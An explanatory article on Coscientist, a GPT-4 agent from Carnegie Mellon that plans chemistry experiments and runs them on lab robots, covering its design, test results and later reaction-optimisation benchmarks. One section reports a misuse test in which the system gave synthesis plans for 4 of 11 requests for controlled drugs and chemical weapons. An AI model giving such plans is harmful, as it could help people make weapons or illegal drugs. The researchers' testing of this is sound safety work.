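# Coscientist: Carnegie Mellon's GPT-4 agent for chemistry experiments

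## What is Coscientist, and how does it turn a request into an experiment?

Coscientist is a software system that takes a request for a chemistry experiment in plain English, looks up how to do it, and writes code for laboratory machines to carry it out. Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes built it at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in the spring of 2023. Its main component is OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text and code in reply to a prompt.

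Coscientist is an agent, meaning that an LLM repeatedly chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again. An LLM on its own only produces text, but Coscientist can also search the web, run calculations, look things up in equipment manuals and run experiments on real hardware. Google's AI co-scientist, the subject of Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), is a separate system of Gemini-based agents that proposes and ranks research hypotheses.

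### From first trials to *Nature*

Gomes's group began trying language models on scientific tasks in October 2022. It started with GPT-2 and BERT, which are older and much weaker than GPT-4, and struggled, as Gomes recalls in *Breaking Boundaries*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. After OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, Gomes wrote what he calls a "janky prototype" and sent it to his two doctoral students, along with an idea for turning English into laboratory code. They never used the prototype, and within about a day Boiko had built something better.

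Gomes had a fairly narrow problem in mind. Carnegie Mellon was setting up a remotely operated laboratory that runs experiments submitted as code, and he worried that bench chemists would avoid it because they would first have to learn an unfamiliar programming language.

Coscientist was first described, under the name "Agent", in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), a preprint dated 11 April 2023, four weeks after GPT-4 came out. The system was given three tasks: searching hardware documentation, controlling a liquid-handling robot, and solving problems that need several instruments or sources of information at once. *Nature* received the manuscript on 20 April and published it on 20 December as *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023). By then the system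 was called Coscientist and had six tasks. The paper added a scored test of synthesis planning, a run in a commercial cloud laboratory and a test of finding high-yielding reaction conditions. Gomes says he preferred "coscientist" to "cochemist" because nothing in the design ties it to chemistry.

The *Nature* paper added a fourth author, Ben Kline of the company Emerald Cloud Lab, who had only been thanked in the preprint for help with documentation. Boiko designed the overall software and wrote most of its modules. MacKnight wrote the module that searches manuals, and Kline studied how it behaved with Emerald's own programming language. Another group released a preprint at the same time on ChemCrow, an agent that gives an LLM a set of chemistry software tools.

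### The machines and the chemistry

A liquid handler is a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between wells, the small cups in a plastic plate. The Carnegie Mellon group used the OT-2, an inexpensive benchtop model from Opentrons. It takes instructions in Python, a common programming language, through a published application programming interface (API), the set of commands that outside software can send it.

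A cloud laboratory is a warehouse with hundreds of instruments, where robots and technicians carry out experiments that customers send in as code. Gomes compares it to cloud computing. Emerald Cloud Lab, founded by two Carnegie Mellon alumni, runs one in South San Francisco. Its customers write their experiments in Symbolic Lab Language (SLL), which Wolfram's *Emerald Cloud Lab* describes as a specialised extension of the Wolfram Language.

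The OT-2 in Gomes's laboratory carried out the chemical reactions, and Emerald's facility analysed a standard sample of caffeine. Some accounts of Coscientist confuse the two.

Those reactions were cross-couplings, which join two molecular fragments using a palladium catalyst. In the Suzuki reaction, one fragment carries a boron group and the other a halogen atom such as bromine or iodine. The palladium first inserts between the halogen and the carbon attached to it. The boron compound's fragment then moves from the boron to the palladium. Finally, the two fragments join through a new carbon–carbon bond and separate from the palladium, which can then repeat the cycle. For example, phenylboronic acid and bromobenzene give biphenyl, two linked benzene rings. The Sonogashira reaction uses an alkyne, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond, in place of the boron compound. The Buchwald–Hartwig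 reaction joins carbon to nitrogen.

Chemists use these reactions widely. Stoughton (2023), in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, mentions their use in making medicines for asthma and inflammation and the organic semiconductors in phone screens. Three of the chemists who developed palladium-catalysed coupling shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The reactions are also a good test of a planning system, because the planner has to choose compatible partners, a catalyst and a base, and get the proportions right.

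### The Planner and its four commands

Coscientist's Planner, a single GPT-4 chat session, chooses what to do next. A chat model works from a running list of messages made up of standing instructions in a "system prompt", messages from the user, and its own earlier replies. Boiko and colleagues added the output of every command to that list as a user message, so GPT-4 receives a search result or an error report in the same form as the scientist's original request.

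The system prompt defines four commands. According to the preprint, it also sets a rough order of work: reason about each action, search the internet, calculate all quantities, then run the reaction. It includes an estimate that understanding a task takes at least ten steps on average, presumably to keep the model from rushing to the experiment.

The GOOGLE command sends a question to the Web searcher, a separate language model, which turns it into search queries and runs them on Google. In the preprint version, the Web searcher received the first ten results, excluding PDFs. It can then open individual pages, extract the text and compile an answer, so the Planner never has to read the raw pages. The team first thought the older and faster GPT-3.5 was good enough for this job. GPT-4 did better in the *Nature* paper's later comparison, mainly because GPT-3.5 kept breaking the instructions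 on output format.

PYTHON runs code that the Planner has written. This matters because language models of that generation were unreliable at arithmetic, and a recipe with the wrong quantities is useless even if the chemistry is good. Gomes says that giving the system a way to run code was Boiko's idea. The code runs without a language model in a Docker container, a sealed-off environment that keeps a badly written or unexpected program from affecting the rest of the computer.

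The DOCUMENTATION command sends a question to the Docs searcher, which finds and summarises the relevant parts of an equipment manual. EXPERIMENT sends finished code to the Automation module, which runs it on the hardware. If there is no suitable hardware, EXPERIMENT can instead produce a written procedure for a person to follow. For one task, the team added a UVVIS command, which passes a plate to an instrument that measures how much light a sample absorbs at each wavelength.

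Three of the five modules are language models (the Planner, the Web searcher and the Docs searcher), while Code execution and Automation are ordinary software. In the published architecture, the Planner analyses data by writing Python, although Chemistry World counts a separate GPT-4 module for this. The *Nature* paper includes Claude 1.3 only as a comparison in the synthesis-planning test, but the university's announcement, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023), lists Anthropic's Claude among the models the system uses.

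The loop also lets Coscientist repair its own code. In one example from the preprint, Coscientist was asked to study the Suzuki reaction. The Planner wrote a short program to calculate quantities and imported SymPy, a mathematics package that the container did not have. It received Python's error report as the next message and rewrote the calculation without the package. The new program ran but displayed nothing, because its last line only named the results, which Python displays in an interactive session but not when running a saved script. A third version added a print command and returned 0.102 g of bromobenzene and 0.079 g of phenylboronic acid for 100 mg of biphenyl.

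Boiko and colleagues called this kind of self-correction the most remarkable reasoning ability the Agent had shown. The first repair required GPT-4 to read an ordinary error report and find another way to do the calculation. The second was less impressive than their description suggests, because the message the Planner received after a run that printed nothing included an instruction to use the print function.

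### Searching the manuals

GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Gomes found that the model could already write plausible programs for the OT-2, but some of the code would no longer run because Opentrons had since updated its commands. The team could not retrain GPT-4, so it supplied the current manual, a few pages at a time.

The method uses an embedding model, which turns a passage of text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that passages about similar things get vectors that lie close together. The team ran all 14 sections of the OT-2 programming manual through OpenAI's embedding model, ada, and stored the results. When the Planner issues a DOCUMENTATION query, ada turns the query into a vector too, and the software selects the sections with the nearest vectors. It retrieves as many as fit within 7,800 tokens (the word fragments in which language models measure text), so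 that the relevant material arrives in one step. The manual's "Getting Started" page is always in the system prompt.

Vector search can match a request to "heat and shake mixtures" to a section called "Hardware modules". A keyword index would have been simpler, but it only finds pages that share words with the query. The general technique of retrieving text for a model to use is called retrieval-augmented generation.

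The heater–shaker, an OT-2 add-on that warms and shakes a plate, was needed for the cross-coupling reactions. It was a good test of all this because Opentrons released it after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have learned its commands beforehand. The correct code sets a target temperature, waits for the plate to reach it, sets a shaking speed and later switches off both functions, using method names specific to the device. In the cross-coupling experiment, the Planner got one of those names wrong and corrected the program after querying the documentation.

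SLL was harder because GPT-4 didn't know the language at all. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and had asked it for Emerald code without providing documentation. It made up realistic-looking syntax. Emerald kept SLL exclusive until August 2023, when it opened the language for research use, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Emerald Cloud Lab makes Symbolic Lab Language open source for research* (2023). But the manuals were already online that spring, and the Carnegie Mellon team worked from those.

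Emerald's guide briefly describes each type of experiment the facility can run (114 in the *Nature* version), and each type corresponds to one function in SLL. Coscientist first matches the request against these descriptions to choose a function. A separate GPT-4 session then condenses the chosen function's full documentation, keeping the exact syntax, and the Planner writes its code from the condensed version. In the published example, the function was ExperimentHPLC, which runs high-performance liquid chromatography, a way of separating the compounds in a liquid. The team also gave the Docs searcher a catalogue of 1,110 samples that Emerald keeps in stock, so that a search for "acetonitrile" would return the matching samples.

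The matching step worked in every case the team reported, though by a generous standard. When asked how to find out what is in a complex mixture, the preprint's version returned sixteen functions, ranging from liquid chromatography to X-ray diffraction. All of them are relevant, but a chemist would still have to make most of the decision about which to use.

### A request for aspirin, step by step

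One of the shorter logs in the preprint's appendix shows how the commands fit together. The request was for a synthesis of aspirin.

The Planner began with a GOOGLE command for the aspirin synthesis reaction. The Web searcher's answer named the two starting materials, salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, with sulfuric acid as the catalyst, and gave the balanced equation:

C₇H₆O₃ + C₄H₆O₃ → C₉H₈O₄ + C₂H₄O₂

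One molecule of salicylic acid and one of acetic anhydride give one molecule of aspirin and one of acetic acid. According to the answer, adding water makes the aspirin precipitate, so a chemist can filter it off.

Next came the quantities, for a target of 100 mg. (The logs for ibuprofen, aspartame and biphenyl all aim for 100 mg as well, so the figure probably comes from the standing instructions.) The Planner wrote a short Python program and ran it with the PYTHON command. Aspirin has a molar mass of 180.16 g/mol, so 100 mg is

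100 / 180.16 = 0.555 mmol.

The equation is one-to-one, so the reaction needs 0.555 mmol of each starting material. Multiplying by their molar masses gives the weights:

- salicylic acid: 0.555 mmol × 138.12 g/mol = 76.67 mg
- acetic anhydride: 0.555 mmol × 102.09 g/mol = 56.67 mg

The program's output went back to the Planner, which repeated the two weights and wrote that a small amount of sulfuric acid would be enough. It then issued a DOCUMENTATION command for an aspirin synthesis procedure in the cloud laboratory. The log ends there, and no aspirin was made.

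The arithmetic is right, and the chemistry is the standard textbook route. But the Planner assumed a 100% yield "for simplicity", and real reactions yield less. At 80%, these quantities would produce 80 mg, and making 100 mg would take 25% more of each starting material. The log also omits the temperature, the reaction time and the amount of acid, which a chemist or a robot would need before starting. The last query may not have supplied them either, since Emerald's guide describes what its instruments can do, not how to run specific reactions.

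## What did it plan and carry out, and how well?

Gomes's group tested Coscientist's written plans and answers as well as its use of real equipment. It planned syntheses of common compounds and, in a safety test, answered requests for illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Using the equipment, it analysed caffeine, dispensed food colouring and carried out two cross-coupling reactions. The optimisation game involved no new laboratory work because it used yields other chemists had already measured.

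### Planning syntheses on paper

Boiko and colleagues tested the Web searcher module by asking it for detailed procedures for synthesizing seven compounds: acetaminophen (paracetamol), aspirin, benzoic acid, ethyl acetate, ibuprofen, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. They ran the module on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5, and gave the same requests to five models without web access: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, one of the best open-source models at the time. Nobody made the compounds as part of this test.

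The authors graded the answers themselves:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Very detailed and chemically accurate procedure |
| 4 | Detailed and accurate, but without quantities |
| 3 | Correct chemistry, but no step-by-step procedure |
| 2 | Extremely vague or unfeasible |
| 1 | Wrong, or ignores the instructions |

Any score below 3 counted as a failure. The authors say that this kind of labelling is inherently subjective and that other graders might have scored the answers differently.

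GPT-4 with web search got a 5 in every trial for acetaminophen, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. Among the models without search, the two versions of GPT-4 did best and Claude 1.3 came close. GPT-3.5 did much worse, and Falcon failed most of the time.

Search made a difference for nitroaniline, a benzene ring with an amine group (NH₂) and a nitro group (NO₂). The textbook synthesis starts with aniline, which already has the amine, caps the amine with an acetyl group, adds the nitro group and then removes the cap. GPT-4 without search only occasionally got this right. GPT-3.5 proposed the more obvious route of adding the nitro group directly to aniline with nitric and sulfuric acids. Strong acid also adds a proton to the amine, which changes where the nitro group attaches, and the authors say the result would be a mixture with very little of the right compound.

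None of the models without search found a correct route to ibuprofen. In one published example, GPT-4 on its own gave steps that made no chemical sense. With search, GPT-4 just reached the pass mark of 3, which means the chemistry was right but a chemist would still have to work out how to do each step.

For ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, GPT-4 with web search scored lower than some of the models without search. The authors suggest this may be because the compounds are so common. Presumably the models had already seen many procedures for them in training, so searching the web helped little.

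The scale also favours models that can search the web. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 all mean that the chemistry is correct and differ only in the level of detail, so a model could gain two points by finding a web page with a full recipe. A full recipe is useful in a laboratory, but those two points mostly test whether a system can find a known procedure, and all seven compounds have one.

The preprint has two looser examples, which were also planned but not carried out. When Boiko and colleagues asked for a synthesis of aspartame, the system planned a route to a different compound, which lacked a methyl group. They thought a suitable worked example would fix the mistake. They also asked the system to develop a new anticancer drug. It searched for current trends, picked a biological target, looked for a molecular scaffold that might act on it and then tried to plan a synthesis. The steps were in a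 sensible order, but nobody made the compound, so there is no evidence that it would have worked as a drug.

By late 2026, language models could plan much harder syntheses without looking anything up. Kamber (2026), in *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*, describes a test that Anthropic ran with chemistry professors Noah Burns of Stanford, Timothy Newhouse of Yale and Sarah Reisman of Caltech. The professors supplied four target molecules from their groups' then-unpublished work. One was GDGT-4, a membrane lipid from microbes called archaea. It has a 68-atom ring and 22 stereocentres, atoms whose three-dimensional arrangement the synthesis has to get right.

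Three Claude models each had one attempt at each target. They received an image of the structure and could run chemistry software, but could not access the internet or the literature. All twelve attempts produced a complete route, taking 26 to 84 minutes each. The professors reviewed the routes without knowing which model had written each one.

Burns called the routes "the kinds of initial retros I expect from early-year grad ...". (A "retro", or retrosynthesis, is a plan worked out backwards from the target molecule.) Newhouse also put them at the level of a first-year graduate student, and Reisman thought the model could help with her group's kind of work. In the Burns and Reisman tests, parts of several routes matched chemistry that the groups had used or investigated. Some of the steps that the professors doubted were ones the models had already listed among the most likely to fail.

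This is a much better test of planning than the one in *Nature*, because the models could not find the answer online and the graders had tried related chemistry at the bench. But these graders also judged plans on paper, and some would be hard to use. The routes to GDGT-4 had 29 to 35 steps. If 30 steps ran in sequence with a 90% yield each, the overall yield would be only about 4%. Kamber also notes that the models kept to well-precedented reactions in the Newhouse and Reisman tests, so those tests don't show whether the models can find a less obvious shortcut.

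### Requests for drugs and chemical weapons

The preprint includes a small misuse test, in which nobody made anything. Boiko and colleagues took compounds from the US Drug Enforcement Administration's two most restricted categories and from a list of known chemical weapons, and asked the system to synthesise them. It responded to the 11 requests as follows:

- It gave a synthesis plan for 4 (36%) and tried to look up documentation for carrying it out.
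- It refused 5 after a web search.
- It refused 2 immediately.

None of Coscientist's modules was a safety filter, so the refusals presumably came from GPT-4's own training. Eleven requests are too few to estimate how often the system would generally comply, and the researchers did not check whether the four plans would work. Still, the four plans show that GPT-4's refusals were not a sufficient safeguard.

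The researchers called the 36% figure alarming. They wanted guardrails against this kind of misuse and asked the AI community, naming OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta, to prioritize safety. They also argued that fully monitored cloud laboratories are safer than machines with only a remote connection, because the major operators screen and monitor what customers do.

### Caffeine in the cloud laboratory

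The cloud-laboratory demonstration was a simple but real experiment. Coscientist wrote SLL code for high-performance liquid chromatography, and Emerald's facility ran it on a caffeine standard, a sample whose contents are already known. In this technique, a pump pushes the sample through a packed column, and a detector records the compounds as peaks as they come out. Compounds that interact more strongly with the packing take longer to come out.

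Emerald's own software chose the column, the liquids that carry the sample through it and how their proportions changed during the run. These choices require most of the chemical judgement in such an analysis. The code template in the *Nature* paper specifies only a sample and an instrument.

Coscientist's contribution was therefore to choose the right function and write a valid command in a language that GPT-4 did not know. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can use an unfamiliar language when given the manual, but weak evidence that Coscientist could design an analysis of an unknown mixture.

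During the run, an air bubble entered the instrument with the caffeine solution. A bubble can distort the signal or reduce the amount of sample injected, and a chemist who noticed one would normally repeat the injection. Boiko and colleagues saw the bubble in the results and concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. They also say that improving the results would take follow-up experiments, with web searches to help choose the column and liquids.

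### Food colouring on the benchtop robot

The first experiments on the OT-2 used coloured liquids. The plate had 96 wells, in eight rows lettered A to H and twelve numbered columns. Boiko and colleagues asked for four patterns:

- a red cross in the centre
- a yellow 3 × 3 rectangle at the upper left
- a blue diagonal starting from the lower left
- one colour in every other row.

Coscientist had the robot's manual but no internet access. It had to turn each description into a list of wells (H1, G2, F3 and so on for the diagonal) and then write a program that moved the liquid. The cross is slightly harder because a plate with eight rows and twelve columns has no central well. The four prompts described the equipment, and three also included an instruction to use at least 10 microlitres so that the colour would be visible.

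The robot ran the programs, and the finished plates closely resembled the requests. The preprint calls the programs for these tasks "mostly accurate", while the *Nature* paper omits "mostly". The published pictures show one plate per pattern, so they don't give a success rate.

A second task combined the robot with the UVVIS command for measuring light absorption. Of the 96 wells, one contained red dye, one yellow and one blue. Coscientist had to find these wells and identify the colour in each. It prepared small samples of the solutions, then requested the measurements. Once it had the name of the data file, it wrote a Python program to find the wavelength that each sample absorbed most strongly.

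Coscientist got the right answer, but only after a prompt asked it to think through how different colours absorb light. That reasoning is the main science in the task. A solution looks yellow because it absorbs blue and violet light and lets the rest through, so a program that matched each absorption peak to the colour of light at that wavelength would label the yellow dye as blue. The preprint's main account of the task leaves out this hint. The demonstration still shows that GPT-4 could request a measurement and write code to analyse the data, but the hint makes it weaker evidence that the model could interpret a spectrum unaided.

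### Two cross-coupling reactions

For the most ambitious laboratory test, the team asked Coscientist to design and run a Suzuki and a Sonogashira reaction on the OT-2. The robot had two pipettes, a plate of stock solutions and a second plate on the heater–shaker, where the reactions would take place. The stock plate held eleven substances:

- phenylboronic acid for the Suzuki reaction and phenylacetylene for the Sonogashira
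- four aryl halides, which are benzene rings carrying a halogen: iodobenzene, bromobenzene, chlorobenzene and *p*-nitroiodobenzene
- two palladium catalysts, one with triphenylphosphine groups and one called PEPPSI–IPr
- two bases, triethylamine and DBU
- the solvent dimethylformamide (DMF).

Coscientist started by searching the web for the two reactions, including the proportions of the reactants and the reaction conditions. About half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. Its top five sources also included journals from the American Chemical Society and the Royal Society of Chemistry.

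It then chose the reagents. Boiko and colleagues write that the system makes no chemistry mistakes, and give the example that it never picked phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. That is an easy mistake to avoid, since any description of the Sonogashira reaction includes the need for an alkyne. That choice leaves 16 combinations of halide, catalyst and base (4 × 2 × 2) for each reaction, and a chemist would expect many of them to give at least some product.

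The choice of halide is more informative, because palladium inserts most easily into a carbon–iodine bond, less easily into carbon–bromine and much less easily into carbon–chlorine. Across repeated runs, Coscientist chose iodobenzene 66% of the time for the Suzuki reaction and bromobenzene 30% of the time. For the Sonogashira reaction, the figures were 84% and 12%. It rarely chose chlorobenzene, the riskiest option.

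The explanations varied too. In the preprint, the system sometimes chose *p*-nitroiodobenzene for its high reactivity and sometimes bromobenzene because it is reactive but less toxic than aryl iodides. Both reasons are reasonable. Some variation was to be expected because the team ran GPT-4 at a high "temperature", which makes its output more random. The authors suggest repeating an experiment many times as a possible way to study how a model reasons, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model made its choice for that reason.

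Next, Coscientist calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program ran successfully after Coscientist used the manual to correct the name of the heater–shaker method. People moved the plates by hand.

Because the stock plate offered few options, the team also tested Coscientist's reagent selection on a computer, using a large library of compounds. It had to propose reactions of five common types, such as esterifications and Diels–Alder reactions, using web search and the chemistry software RDKit. Its performance depended on the type of reaction and varied between runs. The robot did not run any of the proposed reactions.

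### What the analysis of the products shows

The team analysed the two reaction mixtures by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC–MS). The gas chromatograph vaporises the mixture and separates its compounds by how long they take to pass through a column. The mass spectrometer turns the molecules into charged particles, some of which break apart, and measures their masses. A compound that leaves the column at the same time as a pure reference sample and gives the same fragment pattern is very likely the same substance.

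In the Suzuki mixture, Boiko and colleagues found a signal at 9.53 minutes that matched biphenyl, including its molecular mass and a fragment with a mass of 76. The Sonogashira mixture had a signal at 12.92 minutes. Its molecular mass matched diphenylacetylene (tolane), and its fragments looked very close to those of the reference sample.

The wells contained the expected products, but the main article gives no yield for either reaction. Yield is the amount of product as a fraction of the most that the starting materials could give. A reaction with a 5% yield can still produce a clear GC–MS signal, and the article's traces show only relative intensities. To measure the yield, a chemist would have to compare the signal with those from known amounts of the product, or isolate the product and weigh it.

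Another weakness of the Suzuki result is that GC–MS cannot distinguish biphenyl made by the intended reaction from biphenyl made when phenylboronic acid couples with itself. This self-coupling can happen in the presence of palladium, especially if there is oxygen. Both catalysts on the plate contain palladium that must gain electrons before it can start the Suzuki cycle. It often gains them by joining two molecules of boronic acid, so a chemist would expect a trace of biphenyl even if the intended reaction failed.

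The Suzuki reaction probably worked, since it is a reliable reaction. A control well without the aryl halide would have been a simple check, because any biphenyl in it would have come from the boronic acid alone. Using *p*-nitroiodobenzene would have been another, because the cross-coupled product would carry a nitro group. The main article reports neither check.

The Sonogashira result is more convincing because mass spectrometry can easily distinguish tolane from the product that forms if phenylacetylene couples with itself. Tolane has a molecular mass of 178, while the self-coupling product, diphenylbutadiyne, has a mass of 202.

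## Could it find good conditions for palladium-catalysed reactions?

GPT-4 found better conditions as it received results, at least in tables of reactions that chemists had already run. Boiko and colleagues reported that it also beat Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. But their Bayesian baseline looks weak, and later comparisons with stronger ones have given mixed results.

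### The game and its two datasets

The yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction can range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the base, the solvent and the ligand (a molecule that binds to the palladium and changes how it reacts). Chemists often find a good combination by trial and error, and every trial takes time and uses up materials.

Boiko and colleagues turned this search into a game. On each turn, GPT-4 commented on the previous result, chose a set of conditions and gave a chemical reason for the choice. Software then looked up the yield and sent it back. A game lasted at most 20 turns. The only hard rule was that GPT-4 had to write its choice in JSON, a structured text format that software can read.

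The yields came from enumerated datasets, tables of results for which chemists had already measured every combination, so nobody ran a new reaction. Using a table makes it easy to replay the game many times, and the researchers know the best possible yield. But the test leaves out anything that could go wrong in the laboratory, and the table contains only options that a chemist once thought worth testing.

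One dataset, which Perera and colleagues published in 2018, covers Suzuki reactions run in flow, with pumps pushing the reagents through tubing. For these reactions, GPT-4 chose the ligand, base and solvent. The other dataset, which Abigail Doyle's group published the same year, covers Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, for which GPT-4 chose the ligand, base and additive.

Twenty turns covered 5.2% of the Suzuki combinations and 6.9% of the Buchwald–Hartwig ones, so the totals were about 384 and 288. The second number is exactly 4 ligands × 3 bases × 24 additives, so each game presumably kept the starting materials the same. GPT-4 was therefore searching a few hundred combinations at a time, although the full datasets contain thousands and the paper describes campaigns "involving thousands of examples".

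### Scoring the game

The score for a single turn is the normalized advantage:

normalized advantage = (yield − mean) / (maximum − mean)

The mean and maximum yields are taken over all the combinations GPT-4 could have chosen. A score of 1 means it found the best conditions, 0 means the yield was average, and a negative score means the yield was below average. The normalized maximum advantage (NMA) is the best score so far, so it cannot fall.

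Suppose that the mean yield is 40%, the maximum is 100%, and the first three choices give 55%, 46% and 85%. The first score is (55 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.25, and the rest follow in the same way:

| Turn | Yield | Normalized advantage | NMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

NMA is closer to what a chemist cares about, since one good set of conditions is enough. But it is easy to misread, because it also rises for a player who guesses at random. The chance that 20 random guesses all miss the top 5% of conditions is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so 20 random guesses find at least one of the top conditions about 64% of the time.

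The effect on the score can be large. If yields were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best of 20 random guesses would average about 95%, which is an NMA of about 0.90. Real yields often bunch at the low end, which would lower that figure, so a graph of NMA needs a line for random search to show by how much. Boiko and colleagues mention no such line in the article's text or figure captions.

### How GPT-4 did

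On the Suzuki data, the team compared GPT-4 with and without ten yields from random combinations provided at the start. These yields improved its first guess, which was sometimes bad without them. Both versions ended at the same NMA, perhaps because both were already close to the best yield in the table.

GPT-3.5 also played the game, without a head start. It produced very few usable results, mostly because it kept failing to write valid JSON, so we can learn little from the game about its ability in chemistry.

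GPT-4's normalized advantage rose during the game. This is the best evidence that it was using the results, because random guesses would average zero on every turn. But a player can also raise this score by staying close to its best conditions so far, or even repeating them, without finding anything better.

For the Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, the team gave GPT-4 the compounds either by name or as SMILES strings, which write a molecule's structure as text (bromobenzene is Brc1ccccc1). GPT-4 did about equally well with both. In some games it also worked out from the strings alone whether a compound was rich or poor in electrons, and used this to explain how it would react.

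### The Bayesian baseline

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model from the results so far. The model predicts a yield for each untested combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A rule uses both numbers to pick the next experiment, and the result goes back into the model.

Suppose the model predicts a 70% yield for one combination, give or take 5 points, and 60% for another, give or take 20. One common rule adds twice the uncertainty to each prediction, which gives scores of 80 and 100. The method would test the second combination, even though its predicted yield is lower, because it could be much better. Testing uncertain options is called exploration, and sticking with options that already look good is called exploitation.

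On the Suzuki data, both versions of GPT-4 had a higher NMA and normalized advantage than Bayesian optimisation. But the Bayesian method's normalized advantage stayed around zero for the whole game. Even with up to 20 results to learn from, it chose conditions about as good as random guesses would be on average.

Boiko and colleagues reply that the flat line may not reflect how well the method works, because the two approaches may balance exploration and exploitation differently. They say readers should compare NMA instead. They also found that varying the number of starting samples didn't help the Bayesian method, and that the pattern was the same for every pair of starting materials.

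The reply is partly right. A method that explores a lot can test many poor conditions and still find an excellent one. But without a line for random search, NMA can't show whether the Bayesian method learned anything, since its NMA would rise even if it hadn't. The result shows that GPT-4 beat this Bayesian set-up, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 would beat a well-tuned one.

### Were the answers in the training data?

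Both datasets came out in 2018, about three years before GPT-4's training data ended. The training data could have included the papers, the tables or later articles discussing which conditions worked best.

Boiko and colleagues say they don't know whether GPT-4 had already learned the data, but they argue that its first guesses would have been better if it had. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, in which GPT-4 recalls the top row of the table. It doesn't rule out a vaguer memory, such as which ligands tended to do well. The SMILES test doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a SMILES string identifies a compound just as precisely as its name.

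A chemist would also use general chemical knowledge, and unlike a memorised table, it would still help with a new reaction.

More recent reactions give a cleaner test of this knowledge. For *RxnOptBench* (2026), researchers in Shanghai collected 552 tables of tested conditions from 232 papers published in 2025. They asked language models to pick the best complete set of conditions from the options in a table. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, picking correctly 36.8% of the time, against 17.8% for random choice. With partial credit for good but not optimal conditions, it scored 0.725, against 0.540 for random choice.

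The models made a single choice with no feedback, as in the first turn of the game. The results suggest that language models have useful knowledge about reactions they are unlikely to have memorised, though the best model picked the wrong conditions most of the time. The researchers note that using recent papers reduces the risk that the models had already seen the reactions, but doesn't remove it.

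### A larger test from the same laboratory

MacKnight, Regio and colleagues ran a much bigger comparison in Gomes's laboratory, reported in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025). They tested 18 set-ups of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI against six versions of Bayesian optimisation and, this time, random search. They ran each method for 20 games of 20 turns on each of six datasets.

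Language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets that each had a single goal. Their advantage was largest where good conditions were rare. They did worse than Bayesian optimisation on the sixth, a set of copper-catalysed Chan–Lam couplings, where the aim was to make one product while avoiding another.

The six datasets included both of the original ones, but the models now chose the starting materials as well. This raised the number of combinations to 3,696 for the Suzuki reaction and 4,608 for the Buchwald–Hartwig, of which twenty turns covered only about 0.5% and 0.4%. It also made the search less realistic, because a chemist who needs a particular product can't switch to starting materials that react more easily.

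The best yield that Claude models found in a typical game was 94.0–96.3% for the Suzuki data and 92.4–98.0% for the Buchwald–Hartwig data, depending on the model. (These and the figures below are medians over 20 games.) Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, reaching 81.0%.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models beat Bayesian optimisation by a wide margin on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, but MacKnight and colleagues describe the Bayesian results on the Suzuki data as strong. The 2023 baseline had stayed flat on the Suzuki data. The difference suggests that the problem lay in the earlier set-up, though the comparison isn't exact, because a statistical model may learn fairly easily which starting materials react well.

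Two of the other datasets show how much the choice of baseline matters. The table gives the best result in a typical game, as a yield or as the share of starting material that reacted:

| Method | Amide coupling | Reductive amination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Random search | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Bayesian optimisation (expected improvement) | 88.5% | 76.0% |

Bayesian optimisation using "expected improvement", a common rule for picking the next experiment, did worse than random search on both datasets, although some other versions did better. On the reductive amination data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the expected-improvement version by 21 points but did not beat random search.

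The amide result is more impressive. Claude clearly outperformed random search, and MacKnight and colleagues say the dataset was probably too recent to be in the training data. Still, amide coupling is one of the most common reactions in drug research, so the models would have had plenty of general knowledge about it.

Some of the language models kept proposing conditions they had already tested, which wasted turns, while the Bayesian software ruled out repeats automatically. On the Chan–Lam data, which had about three measurements for each set of conditions, the models may have given too much weight to a single high result. Several models improved when given the original paper along with the task.

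The authors recommend language models for well-studied reactions where good conditions are rare, and Bayesian optimisation for unfamiliar chemistry and for quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature. They released Iron Mind, a website where people, language models and Bayesian methods can play the same games and appear on a public leaderboard. One purpose is to collect games played by chemists, since there are few direct comparisons with human experts.

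### A test with the chemistry hidden

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets. Two involved palladium-catalysed reactions, and the rest covered proteins, short peptides, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts.

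To find out where any advantage came from, they gave the models three versions of each task:

- The full version named the reaction and every compound.
- The "alias" version replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept general properties such as size and charge.
- The "blind" version removed the chemistry altogether and presented the options as things like cars, animals and trees.

If a model had memorised a dataset, hiding the names should lower its score sharply. If it was using general chemistry, it should do about as well with the alias version and worse with the blind one. If it was only spotting patterns in the results, it should score similarly on all three versions.

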